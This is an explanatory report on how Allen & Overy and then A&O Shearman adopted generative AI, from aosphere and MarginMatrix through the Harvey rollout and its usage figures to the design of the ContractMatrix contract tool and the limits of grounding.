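# How A&amp;O Shearman adopted generative AI before its $1.1bn strategy of November 2026

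## Who are the firms, and what technology had they built before 2022?

A&O Shearman is a global law firm based in London that advises companies, banks and governments on deals, lending, disputes and regulation. It is also an early user of generative AI, software that produces new text instead of only searching or sorting existing text. Its larger predecessor, Allen & Overy, began testing Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, in November 2022, and later built a contract tool called ContractMatrix. On 5 November 2026 the merged firm valued a five-year AI programme at $1.1bn. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) pointed out that most of that sum is lawyers' time, not cash. Those hours count as an investment because the firm could have billed clients for them.

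### Two firms and a merger

Allen & Overy was one of the "magic circle", five prestigious law firms based in London, and Shearman & Sterling was based in New York. In May 2023 the two firms announced a plan to merge. That October, more than 99% of the votes cast at each firm favoured the merger, according to Shearman & Sterling (2024). City AM's *A&O Shearman* reported that each firm wanted access to more markets. The merger took effect on 1 May 2024, and A&O Shearman announced that month that it had about 7,000 people in 28 countries, including nearly 4,000 lawyers, about 800 of them partners, and combined revenue of about $3.5bn.

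Allen & Overy brought most of the merged firm's revenue and most of the technology built in-house. In its last year before the merger, it had client revenue of £2.2bn ($2.7bn), according to Bloomberg Government's *A&O Partners Earned £2.2 Million Year Ahead of Shearman Merger* (2024).

The merged firm, A&O Shearman, reported revenue of $3.7bn for the year to 30 April 2026, level with the year before in dollars. Its profit before tax rose 14% to $1.6bn.

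### How a law firm earns its money

Equity partners own a law firm like A&O Shearman and share its profit. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually more junior, who do much of the drafting and document review. The firm charges clients more for an associate's time than that time costs, and the difference goes to the partners. Law Gazette reported that A&O Shearman's profit was 43% of revenue in the year to April 2026, or $2.9m for each equity partner.

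Law firms traditionally charge by the billable hour, an hour of a lawyer's work charged to a client. The main alternative is a fixed fee, agreed for a piece of work however many hours it takes. Software that speeds up the work leaves a firm with fewer hours to bill, but under a fixed fee the firm earns the same amount for less work.

Suppose, for example, that an associate takes ten hours to review a set of contracts. The firm charges $500 an hour and spends $200 an hour on salary and overheads. A new tool cuts the job to six hours.

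| Invented example | Ten hours of work | Six hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Billed by the hour | Income $5,000, profit $3,000 | Income $3,000, profit $1,800 |
| Fixed fee of $5,000 | Income $5,000, profit $3,000 | Income $5,000, profit $3,800 |

In a real firm, an associate's salary does not fall when a job gets shorter, so the firm gains from the four spare hours only if the associate spends them on other work that a client will pay for. If such work exists, the firm also loses nothing overall under hourly billing, because four more hours at $500 bring its total income back to $5,000. The client may also learn that the job now takes six hours and ask for a lower fixed fee next time.

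Clients were pushing for lower prices well before generative AI. Allen & Overy's research in 2014 found that four in ten UK clients wanted to spend less with conventional law firms and that 70% already used contract lawyers, according to Legal Business' *If it ain't broke…*, a 2016 analysis of the firm's newer ventures. The firm's first large responses relied on cheaper labour. It announced a support centre in Belfast in 2011 and introduced Peerpoint, a pool of freelance lawyers, in 2013.

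A partnership finds it harder to build a product than to hire in a cheaper city. Marc-Henri Chamay, the engineer who ran the firm's oldest online business, told Legal Business that investing before there was anything to sell was "potentially disturbing" for firms used to charging straight away. Partners share out each year's profit, so the investment reduces their income immediately, and some will retire before it earns a return.

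### What Allen & Overy built and sold

Chamay's business, aosphere, began because derivatives clients kept sending the firm similar questions and the lawyers had no clear way to charge for the answers. The firm recruited Chamay in 2001 and put the answers into an online subscription service. It was called Derivative Services until 2015, when it was renamed aosphere. The service grew slowly, from about 40 clients in 2008 to 298 by the time of the 2016 analysis, when 98% of subscribers were renewing. In 2014 it made a profit of £2.05m on revenue of £7.45m. By 2016 its subscriptions brought in more than £10m a year, a tiny part of Allen & Overy's revenue of £1.31bn.

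By October 2023 aosphere had more than 725 clients and 15,000 users, according to Legal Futures' *PE investor takes next step into law with deal for A&O spinoff*. That month Allen & Overy sold a majority stake to Inflexion and Endicott Capital, Bloomberg Law's *Allen & Overy Selling Majority Stake in Legal Tech Platform* (2023) reported. The firm kept what it called a significant minority stake. The sale helped lift the firm's profit in its last year before the merger. Aosphere is the clearest case of Allen & Overy turning legal knowledge into an asset that an outsider would buy, a process that took about two decades.

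MarginMatrix, launched in 2016, was a response to changes in the rules on derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and banks agree many of them privately. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators moved to make the parties to such contracts hand over more collateral, known as margin, unless a clearing house stood between them. Allen & Overy estimated that a large banking group would need about $10bn of extra margin at first and thousands of new contracts, according to Legal Business' *Magic Circle meets big four*.

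In 2015 David Wakeling, then a junior partner in derivatives, came up with the idea for a system that encoded the legal requirements of several countries and drafted contracts that met them. Allen & Overy let him step away from client work to build a prototype, an arrangement he described to Legal Business as "an investment by the firm in me". The firm claimed that the system cut the time to draft a document from three lawyer hours to three minutes, and the work on 10,000 contracts from 15 years to 12 weeks.

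The second claim follows from the first by arithmetic, so it adds no evidence. Ten thousand documents would take 30,000 hours at three hours each, or 15 years at 2,000 hours a year. At three minutes each, they would take 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. Both figures cover only drafting. Wakeling acknowledged that the other side would probably want to negotiate, and the firm brought in the accountancy group Deloitte to manage that work. A Deloitte partner expected to need more than 100 staff for it. Seven large banks signed up, including Goldman Sachs.

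In 2018 Allen & Overy joined two data and technology companies, IHS Markit and SmartDX, to launch Margin Xchange, an online platform that took derivatives contracts from drafting through negotiation to signature. Holland FinTech's *Allen & Overy, IHS Markit launch tech solution for initial margin regulations* (2018) named Wakeling as the leader of the platform's development. Regulators then eased the initial margin rules it was built for, cutting the industry's workload by an estimated 90%, and the firm shelved the platform as uneconomical, according to *Margin Xchange iced after regulators lift IM burden*.

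IBORMatrix, from 2020, helped amend contracts that used LIBOR, an interest rate that banks and companies around the world relied on and that was coming to an end. According to Artificial Lawyer's *A&O Works With Factor, Eigen + iManage on IBORMatrix Offering* (2020), Factor, a legal services company that worked with Allen & Overy on the project, estimated that 100 million contracts used the rate and that two in five didn't say what would happen when it ended. The tool guided reviewers through each contract as Allen & Overy's lawyers had specified, then used the extracted details to fill in an amending document. Factor's head of strategy, Chris DeConti, described it in Legal IT Insider's *Factor and Allen & Overy join forces to take on LIBOR repapering* as half technology and half knowledge of the legal market. Outside companies supplied software for reading the contracts, and Factor supplied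 lawyers and analysts to make the changes.

Allen & Overy also hosted start-ups at Fuse, a tech incubator that opened in its London office in September 2017. Fuse offered them rent-free space and access to the firm's lawyers and clients, and the firm saw new legal and financial technology early. Seventeen companies had gone through Fuse in its first two years, according to Risk.net's profile *Law firm of the year*. The Global Legal Post's *Allen & Overy unveils tech incubator's 'largest cohort ever'* reported that more than 130 applied for the sixth intake and Fuse took 16.

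### The Markets Innovation Group

The Markets Innovation Group (MIG) brought this work into one team of lawyers, software developers and technologists. It was meant to create tools and services for clients with large legal and regulatory problems, such as those involving thousands of contracts or the laws of many countries. Some of its lawyers also worked in ordinary practice. Allen & Overy's *Marcus Turner* describes an associate who belonged to both MIG and the derivatives practice.

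Tom Roberts, one of MIG's founding partners, also came from derivatives. According to A&O Shearman's *Tom Roberts*, he worked on a series of products from MarginMatrix to ContractMatrix, including BrexitMatrix, which helped banks move trading contracts to companies inside the European Union. Wakeling headed MIG. Before the merger he also led Allen & Overy's AI strategy and chaired its AI steering committee, according to the firm's *David Wakeling*. The team that chose Harvey was therefore led by someone who had already taken a legal product from idea to paying clients and had seen another fail.

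### Shearman & Sterling's record

Shearman & Sterling bought more legal technology than it built. On its graduate recruitment site, Shearman & Sterling (2022) said it had used machine-learning software for several years to make a first pass through hundreds or thousands of documents. The firm found this especially useful for work on fixed or capped fees. It also used machine translation and drafting aids, and it tested products with the lawyers who would use them. In March 2023 Shearman & Sterling (2023) publicised its document automation and a live dashboard of financial figures, built with a company called BigSquare.

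There is little public record of Shearman & Sterling's own use of generative AI before the merger. In its publications on the subject, such as *Leveraging the Broad Potential of Artificial Intelligence While Mitigating the Risks*, the firm advises clients on how to govern the technology but does not describe its lawyers using it.

### How generative AI differs from the earlier tools

MarginMatrix drafted documents using legal requirements that people had coded for one task. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind Harvey, learns patterns from vast amounts of text. It can then produce a letter, a summary or a contract clause by repeatedly predicting the next word. Nobody has to write rules for each type of document, so one product can serve lawyers in many fields.

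The same method can produce a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, because a likely-looking sentence may not be true. In legal work, the output might include a court case that never took place or a clause that is not in the contract under review. In Microsoft's *Setting a precedent* (2024), Wakeling gave this risk as a reason why human judgement remained "paramount".

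Grounding reduces the risk by having the model base its answer on documents that the user or the software supplies. ContractMatrix, for example, draws on collections of approved contracts that the firm calls benches, according to Legal IT Insider's launch report, *A&O launches contract drafting & review tool in partnership with Microsoft and Harvey*. A model can still misread a document or leave out an important exception, but the lawyer has a specific text to check the answer against.

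An agent is an AI system that splits a task into steps, carries them out and combines the results. For example, an agent asked which of 200 leases the sale of a company would affect might list the relevant kinds of clause, search each lease for them and draft a table of its findings. If it leaves a kind of clause off the list, the table will be incomplete even if every later step runs correctly.

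## How did Allen & Overy adopt Harvey in 2022 and 2023?

Allen & Overy first saw a demonstration of Harvey in the autumn of 2022 and had released it across the firm by February 2023. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, so the firm was testing generative AI before most lawyers had tried it.

### What Harvey was

Winston Weinberg and Gabriel Pereyra founded Harvey in 2022. Weinberg had been a litigation associate at the US law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra, his roommate, had researched AI at DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta. In 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *The Models Are the Product* (2025), Pereyra recalled showing language models to Weinberg, who tried them on questions from work. The two then approached OpenAI, which showed them its GPT-4 model before its release and invested in Harvey.

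Harvey's *Careers* page dates the investment by OpenAI's start-up fund to August 2022. The public learned of it in November, when Ambrogi reported in *Stealth Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises $5M in Round Led By OpenAI* that the fund had led a $5m round.

Lawyers typed requests to Harvey in ordinary language and got written replies. Pereyra said that much of the advice the founders received was to pick one narrow task, such as drafting non-disclosure agreements. They built a general assistant instead, because the lawyers who tried Harvey found it could do part of almost any task.

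Accounts differ on which OpenAI model Harvey used at the time. LawSites' *As Allen & Overy Deploys GPT-Based Legal App Harvey Firmwide* (2023) named GPT-3. The version of the firm's announcement now on its website names GPT-4, but the copy in Legal IT Professionals' *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with AI chatbot platform Harvey* refers only to OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until 14 March 2023, so the firm may have kept the name out of its February text and added it later.

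### From a closed test to 43 offices

David Wakeling, the head of MIG, saw a demonstration of Harvey in the autumn of 2022. In ABA Journal's *Law firms moving quickly on AI weigh benefits with risks and unknowns*, he described it as the first time technology had made the hair stand up on the back of his neck.

The test began that November. According to Harvey's customer study *A&O Shearman*, a limited number of lawyers first used the product in a ring-fenced environment, while the firm identified uses and risks and drew up rules. MIG then widened access in stages. Wakeling told Microsoft, in a sponsored article, that the aim was to reach 2,000 lawyers across 43 jurisdictions by Christmas Eve, less than two months after the test began. Harvey's study dates the firm's "enterprise level" rollout to December 2022, which would fit with the firm meeting its target, but neither source gives the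 number of lawyers who had access by then.

Allen & Overy adopted Harvey quickly partly because it needed little preparation and, unlike MarginMatrix, no hand-written rules. In Legal IT Insider's *Allen & Overy breaks the internet (and new ground) with co-pilot Harvey*, a spokesperson said the firm only had to give people a short list of parameters and tips.

Pereyra and Weinberg sold Harvey to a large firm first, although start-ups usually begin with small customers and work upwards. They did so because senior lawyers at a large firm already review their juniors' drafts and could catch the model's mistakes in the same way.

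Allen & Overy said it had integrated Harvey into its global practice, for more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices. Harvey's *Newsroom* lists the firm's announcement under 15 February 2023, a day after a news report about the chatbot.

### What lawyers asked it

The firm gave Legal IT Insider sample prompts. One asked for the outline of a five-slide presentation to an Indian bank about the EU's rules on market abuse. Another asked for an email to a private equity client on how Delaware and New York law differ over a "material adverse effect", a change serious enough to let a buyer walk away from a deal.

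A third asked for a memo on how the US Supreme Court's *Janus* decision affects private-sector unions. The 2018 decision stopped unions from charging fees to government workers who had not joined. It did not cover private companies, so a sound memo has to start with the point that any effect is indirect. Without that point, a model's answer could be fluent but misleading.

Lawyers at the firm described similar uses. Baptiste Aubry, who led the regulatory practice in Luxembourg, gave the example of a ten-slide presentation on setting up a bank there, according to ABA Journal's *Meet Harvey, BigLaw firm's artificial intelligence platform based on ChatGPT*. Lawyers Weekly's *Allen & Overy hires chatbot lawyer, ‘Harvey’* reported that litigators in Perth tried Harvey for summaries of common procedural requirements. Most of these requests were for background research or a first draft, which a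 lawyer who knows the field can check fairly quickly.

### The trial figures

By the end of the trial, around 3,500 lawyers had put around 40,000 queries to Harvey, or about 11 each, according to A&O Shearman's *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023). The trial lasted at most 15 weeks, so the average lawyer asked less than one question a week. Many got access late, however. If everyone had started on Christmas Eve, the average would have been about one and a half a week.

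The count of 40,000 questions from 3,500 lawyers is good evidence that Harvey reached most of the firm quickly, but weaker evidence that most lawyers used it regularly, because a small group could have asked most of the questions. If one lawyer in ten had asked 80 questions, those 350 people would account for 28,000 of the 40,000, and everyone else would have asked about four each on average. The firm also used the figure of 3,500 both for lawyers who would have access to Harvey and for lawyers who had already asked it something, so it may have used one number in place of the other.

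Harvey co-founder Pereyra told LawSites that almost a fourth of the firm used Harvey daily and about 80% used it monthly. If 875 lawyers, a fourth of the firm's 3,500, had each asked one question every working day, they would have reached the trial's total of 40,000 queries in about 46 working days. The trial ran longer than that, so daily use probably reached this level only towards the end. The level seems to have lasted. Allen & Overy's *Responsible AI*, published after the launch of GPT-4, put daily users at around 800 of more than 3,500 people with access.

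Allen & Overy's average was not unusual for a trial. At Ashurst, another global law firm, more than 525 people ran over 4,000 queries in a pilot of Harvey, or about eight each.

Neither count measures whether the answers were correct or whether lawyers used them. The announcement gave no error rate and no comparison with lawyers who worked without Harvey. Wakeling estimated that Harvey saved each lawyer "a couple hours a week-plus", according to Asian Legal Business' *OpenAI-backed startup brings chatbot technology to first major law firm*. The average participant made about one query a week, and that query would have had to save two hours, so the estimate fits frequent users better.

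### The early controls

The firm's main control was a rule, applied at every level of seniority, that a lawyer had to review everything Harvey produced. Harvey carried a disclaimer to the same effect. "You have to validate the output," Francesca Bennetts, a partner in MIG, said in *Responsible AI*. Lawyers were to treat Harvey's text as inspiration and not copy it word for word. Bennetts compared the model to an articulate 13-year-old who can give a convincing answer without recognising the limits of their knowledge.

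Peter Van Dyck, an intellectual property partner, gave the example of asking Harvey for foreign case law that might help in a patent dispute. Harvey suggested several promising cases, which Van Dyck sent to colleagues in the countries concerned for further analysis. Those colleagues would probably have noticed an invented case, since they would have had to find it first.

The firm also had controls besides the review. Lawyers saw rules of use before they started using Harvey, and the firm updated those rules as regulation and its own view of the risks changed. A steering group set the strategy. A group of early adopters, which the firm called its AI Brains Trust, worked out what Harvey did well and badly in each practice and shared this with everyone else. MIG also collected feedback on how lawyers were using the tool and what worried them.

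In February 2023 the firm told Legal IT Insider that lawyers didn't need training to use Harvey. By mid-2023 Karen Buzard, a New York partner, was describing a "robust training and verification program" to the ABA Journal. The two statements are compatible if the training taught lawyers how to check Harvey's answers rather than how to use it.

Wakeling told Microsoft that the risk committee and some board members had also needed new skills, and that by 2024 every committee member considered AI in their daily work. The committee needed these skills to judge a product that could fail in ways that ordinary office software does not. The firm has said little about what the training covered.

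### Client data

The firm described the 40,000 queries as part of its lawyers' "day-to-day client work". The Global Legal Post's *Allen & Overy integrates ChatGPT-style chatbot to boost legal work* also described the tool as intended for active cases. Yet a spokesperson told Legal IT Insider that the firm would not use Harvey on client data "until we know it is safe to do so".

Both statements can be true. A lawyer preparing a presentation for a client can ask about market abuse rules without naming the client or uploading a document. The sample prompts are like this, mentioning an Indian bank without naming it. However, the announcement also listed contract analysis and due diligence among Harvey's uses, and both are hard to do for a client without the client's documents.

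Morris (2023), in *A major international law firm is using an A.I. chatbot*, relayed a Financial Times report that the firm had tested Harvey for months without informing its clients. The spokesperson did not contradict this, telling Legal IT Insider that the firm was in regular contact with clients but had not formally consulted them, as it would not for any new internal tool. If no client data went into Harvey, the firm had kept its clients' information confidential, but a client might still have wanted to know that software had written the first draft of its advice.

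Neither Allen & Overy nor Harvey appears to have published when Harvey first received client data, or on what terms. Harvey's founders were planning to handle client data in February 2023. Weinberg told LawSites that a firm could not put all its clients' matters into one model, because information might leak from one client's work to another's. Harvey would therefore keep separate models with separate permissions.

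By the end of 2023, Allen & Overy had probably approved some way for lawyers to use client documents with AI, though not necessarily with Harvey's own assistant. On 21 December, A&O Shearman's *A&O launches SaaS partnership with Microsoft and Harvey* (2023) announced the launch of ContractMatrix, a contract negotiation tool that runs on Microsoft's cloud. The tool would be of little use if lawyers could not show it the contract.

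Ashurst, another Harvey customer, has been more open about its terms. Its *Artificial intelligence* (2024) rules out tools that mix its clients' data with anyone else's or use that data to train shared models. Allen & Overy may have secured similar promises but has not published them.

### The objections of February 2023

Legal IT Insider reported that technology heads at other firms shared several fears about the launch but did not want to challenge Allen & Overy publicly. Two spoke anonymously.

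Hallucination was the main concern. Alex Hamilton, the chief executive of Radiant Law, said that the underlying technology made things up and did not show its reasoning or its level of confidence. The technology chief of a top-50 UK firm expected accuracy to remain a problem for five to ten years and doubted that Harvey had solved it in a few months.

Harvey's founders replied that training the model on legal material, and then on a firm's own documents, greatly reduced hallucinations. Pereyra told LawSites that in contract review this training cut them "basically to zero", with fewer errors than a contract attorney would make. The LawSites report includes no test results to support this. Allen & Overy's spokesperson pointed to safeguards in the model and argued that hallucination was "inherently less of an issue" in law because of the kinds of questions lawyers would ask.

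Later events weakened that last argument. In March 2023 a lawyer filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, as the ABA Journal recounted. The lawyer had used a general chatbot, so the episode is not evidence about Harvey's accuracy, but it does show that AI can give false answers to legal questions. Models have since improved a great deal. In a 2025 interview, Pereyra said they could do doctoral-level mathematics, though the interview also covered how regular users learn where errors tend to appear. Allen & Overy later grounded ContractMatrix in approved documents rather than relying on better models alone.

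Hamilton also objected that people are bad at checking text that seems fine and at noticing what is missing. A technology chief at a large US firm added that users who don't already know the subject will struggle to tell when the AI is wrong. Allen & Overy answered that a lawyer would review all output, but the objection was that such reviews fail. The investor Zach Abramowitz had a better reply. He told Legal IT Insider that junior lawyers already miss things every day and would miss less with Harvey.

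Abramowitz's claim can be tested by comparing the errors that remain after review with and without the tool. Allen & Overy reported no such comparison when it launched Harvey. It later changed how it recruits, and Wakeling told Microsoft that the firm now asks graduates how they would validate a model's output and look for errors. A blog post shown beside *Ask me anything*, Legal Futures' report on the launch, points out that regulators in England and Wales offer no practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI-assisted work is effective.

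The firm promised to keep client data out of Harvey until it was safe, and Harvey's founders promised firewalls. Pereyra said banks at first wrote to law firms asking them not to use generative AI, but many now write asking them to use it. In 2025 there were still questions about where firms could use client data and what they could train models on.

English law has not settled the matter either. Burges Salmon's *AI and legal privilege* notes that no English court had ruled on whether putting material into an AI system affects its confidentiality. Under official guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. DLA Piper (2026), discussing public AI tools, warned that a supplier's promise of privacy does not guarantee confidentiality. Harvey is not a public chatbot, and a firm can negotiate stricter terms with it. Those terms, which Allen &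 Overy has not disclosed, matter more than the general warning.

The last criticism was that Allen & Overy was helping to train a future competitor. The technology chief of the top-50 firm feared that law firms would improve the AI, the cost of "intelligence" would fall to zero, and the firms would have given away their advantage. Pereyra told LawSites that any training Allen & Overy did would improve only its own model.

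This covers the firm's data but not what Harvey learned by watching its customers. Pereyra later said that much of the product had come from showing it to lawyers and listening to what they needed, such as connections to case law and to the document stores used in deals. Harvey could build those features for every customer. Abramowitz argued that holding back would not have protected the firm anyway, because clients would use the technology themselves and ask why their lawyers did not.

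Harvey had 235 customers by the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Loizos reports in *Leaked Numbers Expose OpenAI's Financials* that by October 2025 it claimed 700 and was valued at $8bn. It sells to rival law firms and to companies' legal departments, which may now keep some work they would once have sent to a firm like Allen & Overy. But A&O Shearman also profits from Harvey's growth, because it takes a share of the software revenue under a 2025 agreement on AI agents.

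### "Exclusive" and "first"

The headline of the February 2023 announcement described an "exclusive launch partnership", but the text below it described Allen & Overy only as the first law firm to partner with Harvey. Both sides declined to disclose the financial terms.

Whatever the exclusivity covered, it did not stop Harvey from working with other firms. Law firms and legal aid groups were already experimenting with Harvey in November 2022, according to *AI Legal Assistant Startup Harvey Raises $5M Led by OpenAI*. On the day of the announcement, Pereyra said that Harvey was starting to work with other large firms. Legal IT Insider named Quinn Emanuel as reportedly one of them. A month later PwC (2023) announced that it had "exclusive" access to Harvey among the Big Four accountancy groups. Allen & Overy's exclusivity was most likely the right to be the first firm that Harvey named in public.

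Allen & Overy's adoption of Harvey helped the startup considerably because other firms no longer had to go first. Greg Lambert, who interviewed Pereyra for 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, called law an industry that "races for second place", in which no firm wants to be the first to try something new. Within months, Harvey raised a further $21m in a round led by the investment firm Sequoia, as Legal IT Insider's *Investment* reported.

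The firm has also claimed to be the first to deploy generative AI across a whole enterprise, but its own accounts give different dates. A&O Shearman's *Tracking the Use of Generative AI in the Legal Profession* says the firm integrated the technology into its practice in November 2022, when the test was only starting. Its *Artificial intelligence* dates the enterprise-level rollout to February 2023. Harvey's date is December 2022.

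The closest challenger is Fisher Phillips, a US employment law firm. It used CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Casetext built on GPT-4. On 1 March 2023, two weeks after Allen & Overy's announcement, Fisher Phillips (2023) described itself as the first major law firm to deploy CoCounsel. Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant* reported that the deployment was firm-wide.

Casetext had started testing CoCounsel well before that. LawSites' *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023) reports that the company had spent six months on it, partly in private trials with about 150 law firms, a dozen of them major. Casetext co-founder Pablo Arredondo told the ABA Journal that Fisher Phillips was helping to validate the technology long before ChatGPT became famous. Allen & Overy was therefore one of several law firms to try OpenAI's newer models in late 2022,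 and probably not the first.

Allen & Overy claimed to be the first law firm to use generative AI based on OpenAI's GPT models. LawSites thought in February 2023 that this appeared to be true, but the earlier tests of CoCounsel are evidence against it. The firm's claim about scale is better supported, because it announced its firm-wide release two weeks before Fisher Phillips announced its own. Microsoft's sponsored article went further and called the firm the first in the world to deploy generative AI at enterprise level. Taken literally, that claim covers every industry, but the article doesn't compare the firm with any other company.

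## What is ContractMatrix, and why did the firm build it?

Allen & Overy launched ContractMatrix on 21 December 2023, ten months after announcing its use of Harvey. Lawyers can use the tool inside Microsoft Word to draft, review and negotiate contracts.

### Why a general assistant was not enough

By early 2023 a lawyer could ask Harvey for a clause and get a passable draft. But contract lawyers usually work from a precedent, which here means a template or an earlier contract, not a court decision. At first the firm kept client data out of Harvey, so Harvey had no past deals to search. Harvey's customer study lists precedent searches and clause comparisons among the tasks the firm thought took up too much of its lawyers' time.

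Wakeling told Microsoft that the firm wanted to speed up contract review while managing the risk of hallucination. If a model invents a court case in a research memo, a lawyer can discover the error by looking the case up, but an unsuitable payment term that the model writes into a contract binds the client once both sides sign.

Wakeling also wanted the tool to sit in Word, which he called "the natural workspace of the lawyer". With a separate chatbot, a lawyer has to copy a clause into the chat and paste the answer back into the contract, checking each time that the numbering and defined terms still fit.

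The firm also had a commercial reason to build ContractMatrix. It could sell its own tool, unlike Harvey, which belonged to another company. In *Allen & Overy launches AI contract drafting tool*, McNamee listed new revenue among the tool's purposes. Wakeling said the firm aimed to "disrupt the legal market before someone disrupts us", according to PYMNTS's *Law Firm Allen & Overy Debuts AI Contract Negotiation Tool*.

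Most of this explanation comes from interviews and marketing for a product the firm was selling. It is plausible, but the firm does not appear to have published a test comparing Harvey alone with ContractMatrix on the same contracts.

### What the firm launched in December 2023

The firm offered ContractMatrix as a website or an add-in that runs inside Word. The firm said the tool could handle any type of contract, including drafts written by the other side, which are harder because they don't follow its own layout or wording.

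Clients could license ContractMatrix as software as a service, paying for access to software that the supplier runs. At launch, more than 1,000 of the firm's lawyers were using it and five large clients had agreed to start in January. A&O Shearman also planned to sell it through Microsoft's online shops for business software, and claimed that no other law firm would have such a product there. Microsoft Marketplace's *ContractMatrix* listing names the firm as the seller.

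Patrick Mischo, the head of the Luxembourg office, told Delano the day after the launch that customers would use the software with their own precedents or templates, and that the firm would provide advice and training. Clients did not necessarily get the firm's own collection of contracts, so those with well-kept templates could expect more from the tool than those whose contracts were disorganized.

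The firm also promised to tune models for individual clients "using a variety of methods", but didn't say which. Tuning can mean training a model further on a client's examples or just adjusting its instructions. The firm's later descriptions focus more on prompts, workflows and playbooks.

Accounts differ on how many lawyers tested the tool before launch. London Futurists' *Gen AI cuts costs by 30%*, the notes to a podcast interview with Wakeling, says 1,000 lawyers tested and honed it to reduce risks such as hallucination. In its launch statement, the firm said only that "many" of the more than 1,000 lawyers using the tool had been heavily involved in testing and development. Neither source gives an error rate.

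### How one clause passes through the tool

According to Legaltech Hub's *ContractMatrix by A&O Shearman LLP*, a user can set up several benches of approved contracts, such as one for each type. Mischo said the firm's lawyers had such collections before ContractMatrix existed and that the firm had put them into the system.

The example below is invented, but it builds on Mischo's example of a lender's lawyer asking for a clause to be made more "lender friendly".

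Suppose a borrower's lawyers send over a draft loan agreement. It lets the lender demand the whole loan back if the borrower misses a payment and still has not paid 15 business days later. The lender wants a much shorter grace period.

1. An associate acting for the lender opens the draft in Word and starts the ContractMatrix add-in.
2. The associate picks a bench of loan agreements in which the firm acted for lenders. A bench of borrowers' agreements would pull the suggestions the wrong way.
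3. The associate searches the bench for grace periods on missed payments. Two earlier contracts allow three business days, and only where a technical error delayed the payment. A third allows five business days whatever the reason.
4. The associate asks for a redraft along the lines of the stricter contracts. The model proposes that the lender may demand repayment as soon as a payment is late, unless a technical error caused the delay and the borrower pays within three business days.
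5. The proposal appears in the draft as tracked changes, with the old words struck out and the new ones marked. The associate accepts it, rejects it or rewrites it.

The last step depends on facts that are not in any bench. If the lender has already promised over the phone to give the borrower five days, the proposed clause is wrong for this deal, even though it is well drafted and matches two real precedents.

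The bench also shows the associate what other lenders have obtained. Mischo said the tool would help lawyers identify market trends to use in negotiations. In the example, the associate could tell the borrower's lawyers that 15 days is far outside the range in the firm's recent deals, without revealing whose deals they were.

### What grounding prevents, and what it does not

The search and redraft in the example resemble retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which software retrieves relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the request. The firm has not described ContractMatrix's search in technical detail, but the London Futurists notes link to an explanation of this method.

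In a talk published by the law firm Seyfarth, a speaker from the legal research company vLex explained how the retrieval can work. The software turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for text with similar meanings. A search for "grace period" can therefore find a clause that uses neither word. The software prompts the model to write only after finding matching text. The model can then adapt that text and supply less wording of its own, which lowers the risk of hallucination.

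The speaker from vLex, a vendor, claimed that this method reduces hallucinations to "next to zero", but that claim was about citing legal authorities that exist. Drafting a contract means writing new text, so a clause isn't false just because it is new. The errors that matter most are clauses that don't suit the deal and false reports about what the contract contains.

Errors in contracts are harder to catch. In June 2026, Law Gazette quoted a director at the contract software company Avvoka, who called invented court citations "the most obvious kind of AI error", because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. By then a public database listed 1,598 legal decisions in cases where generative AI had produced false material. Comparable errors in contracts would be hard to count, since most contracts are private and a bad clause may do no harm until the parties fall out years later.

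Several kinds of error can survive grounding:

- **A poor precedent:** The search may return a clause that the firm accepted only as a concession in a hard negotiation. The text is real, but it is a bad starting point.
- **A clause that doesn't fit:** In the loan example, the precedent may define a business day as one when banks open in London. If the new loan is in dollars, the definition probably needs to include New York as well. The borrowed clause would look right and count the days wrongly.
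- **An omission:** A lawyer who works through a draft clause by clause may never ask about a protection that the draft leaves out altogether. Tracked changes don't help with this, because they mark what the tool altered and not what it left alone.

Some requests also aren't grounded in benches. Users can ask open questions about a contract, and Legaltech Hub describes an alternative to the benches in which the models draft or redraft clauses themselves. A model drafting this way still has the contract's text but no approved wording to follow, so the user relies more on what the model learned in training.

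The firm acknowledged these limits. Mischo said that the tool was "not on autopilot" and could give incorrect answers, so a lawyer would review each contract. In Microsoft's *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool*, Wakeling said there was also "always a cross verification" of the AI's suggestions, but he did not explain whether software or a person does it. Microsoft also mentions built-in restrictions for highly sensitive fields, such as work involving vulnerable groups.

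### Who supplies each layer

The firm built ContractMatrix on top of other companies' technology.

| Layer | Supplier | Owned or rented by the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, past contracts and playbooks | The firm's lawyers, or the client for its own benches | Held by the firm or the client |
| The ContractMatrix application | MIG's lawyers, developers and data scientists | Owned |
| A language model adapted for law | Harvey, through its programming interface | Rented |
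| General language models | OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service | Rented |
| Computing power and data storage | Microsoft Azure | Rented |

ContractMatrix uses a programming interface to send requests to Harvey's technology and receive the answers, so a lawyer can use that technology without opening Harvey. Wakeling said the firm knew "from the outset" that ContractMatrix would include Harvey's model, which he considered the best tuned for lawyers.

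A&O Shearman's staff profile *Katie Grace Matthews* calls ContractMatrix Draft, the drafting product, "proprietary" and Harvey a "third party system". The firm's agreements with Harvey and Microsoft don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether either company has any rights in ContractMatrix Draft or takes a share of its sales.

MIG wrote the application, but lawyers elsewhere in the firm shaped it. A&O Shearman says it builds its AI products with hundreds of lawyers, who test early versions and suggest improvements.

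The firm rented hosting from Microsoft, so it didn't have to buy servers before it knew how many customers it would have. John O'Donovan, the firm's chief technology officer, told Microsoft that running such infrastructure was "quite an intimidating job for a law firm". Many clients already used Microsoft's products, which made the tool easier to install. But the arrangement makes the firm dependent on Microsoft, as Wakeling acknowledged when he said, "We couldn't do this without Azure."

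The firm's two suppliers of language models both relied on OpenAI, as Legal IT Insider noted at the launch. In October 2024, the London Futurists notes still described Harvey as based on GPT-4. Using both suppliers let the firm choose between a general model and one adapted for law, but it gave less protection against a fault, price rise or change of terms at OpenAI than two independent suppliers would have.

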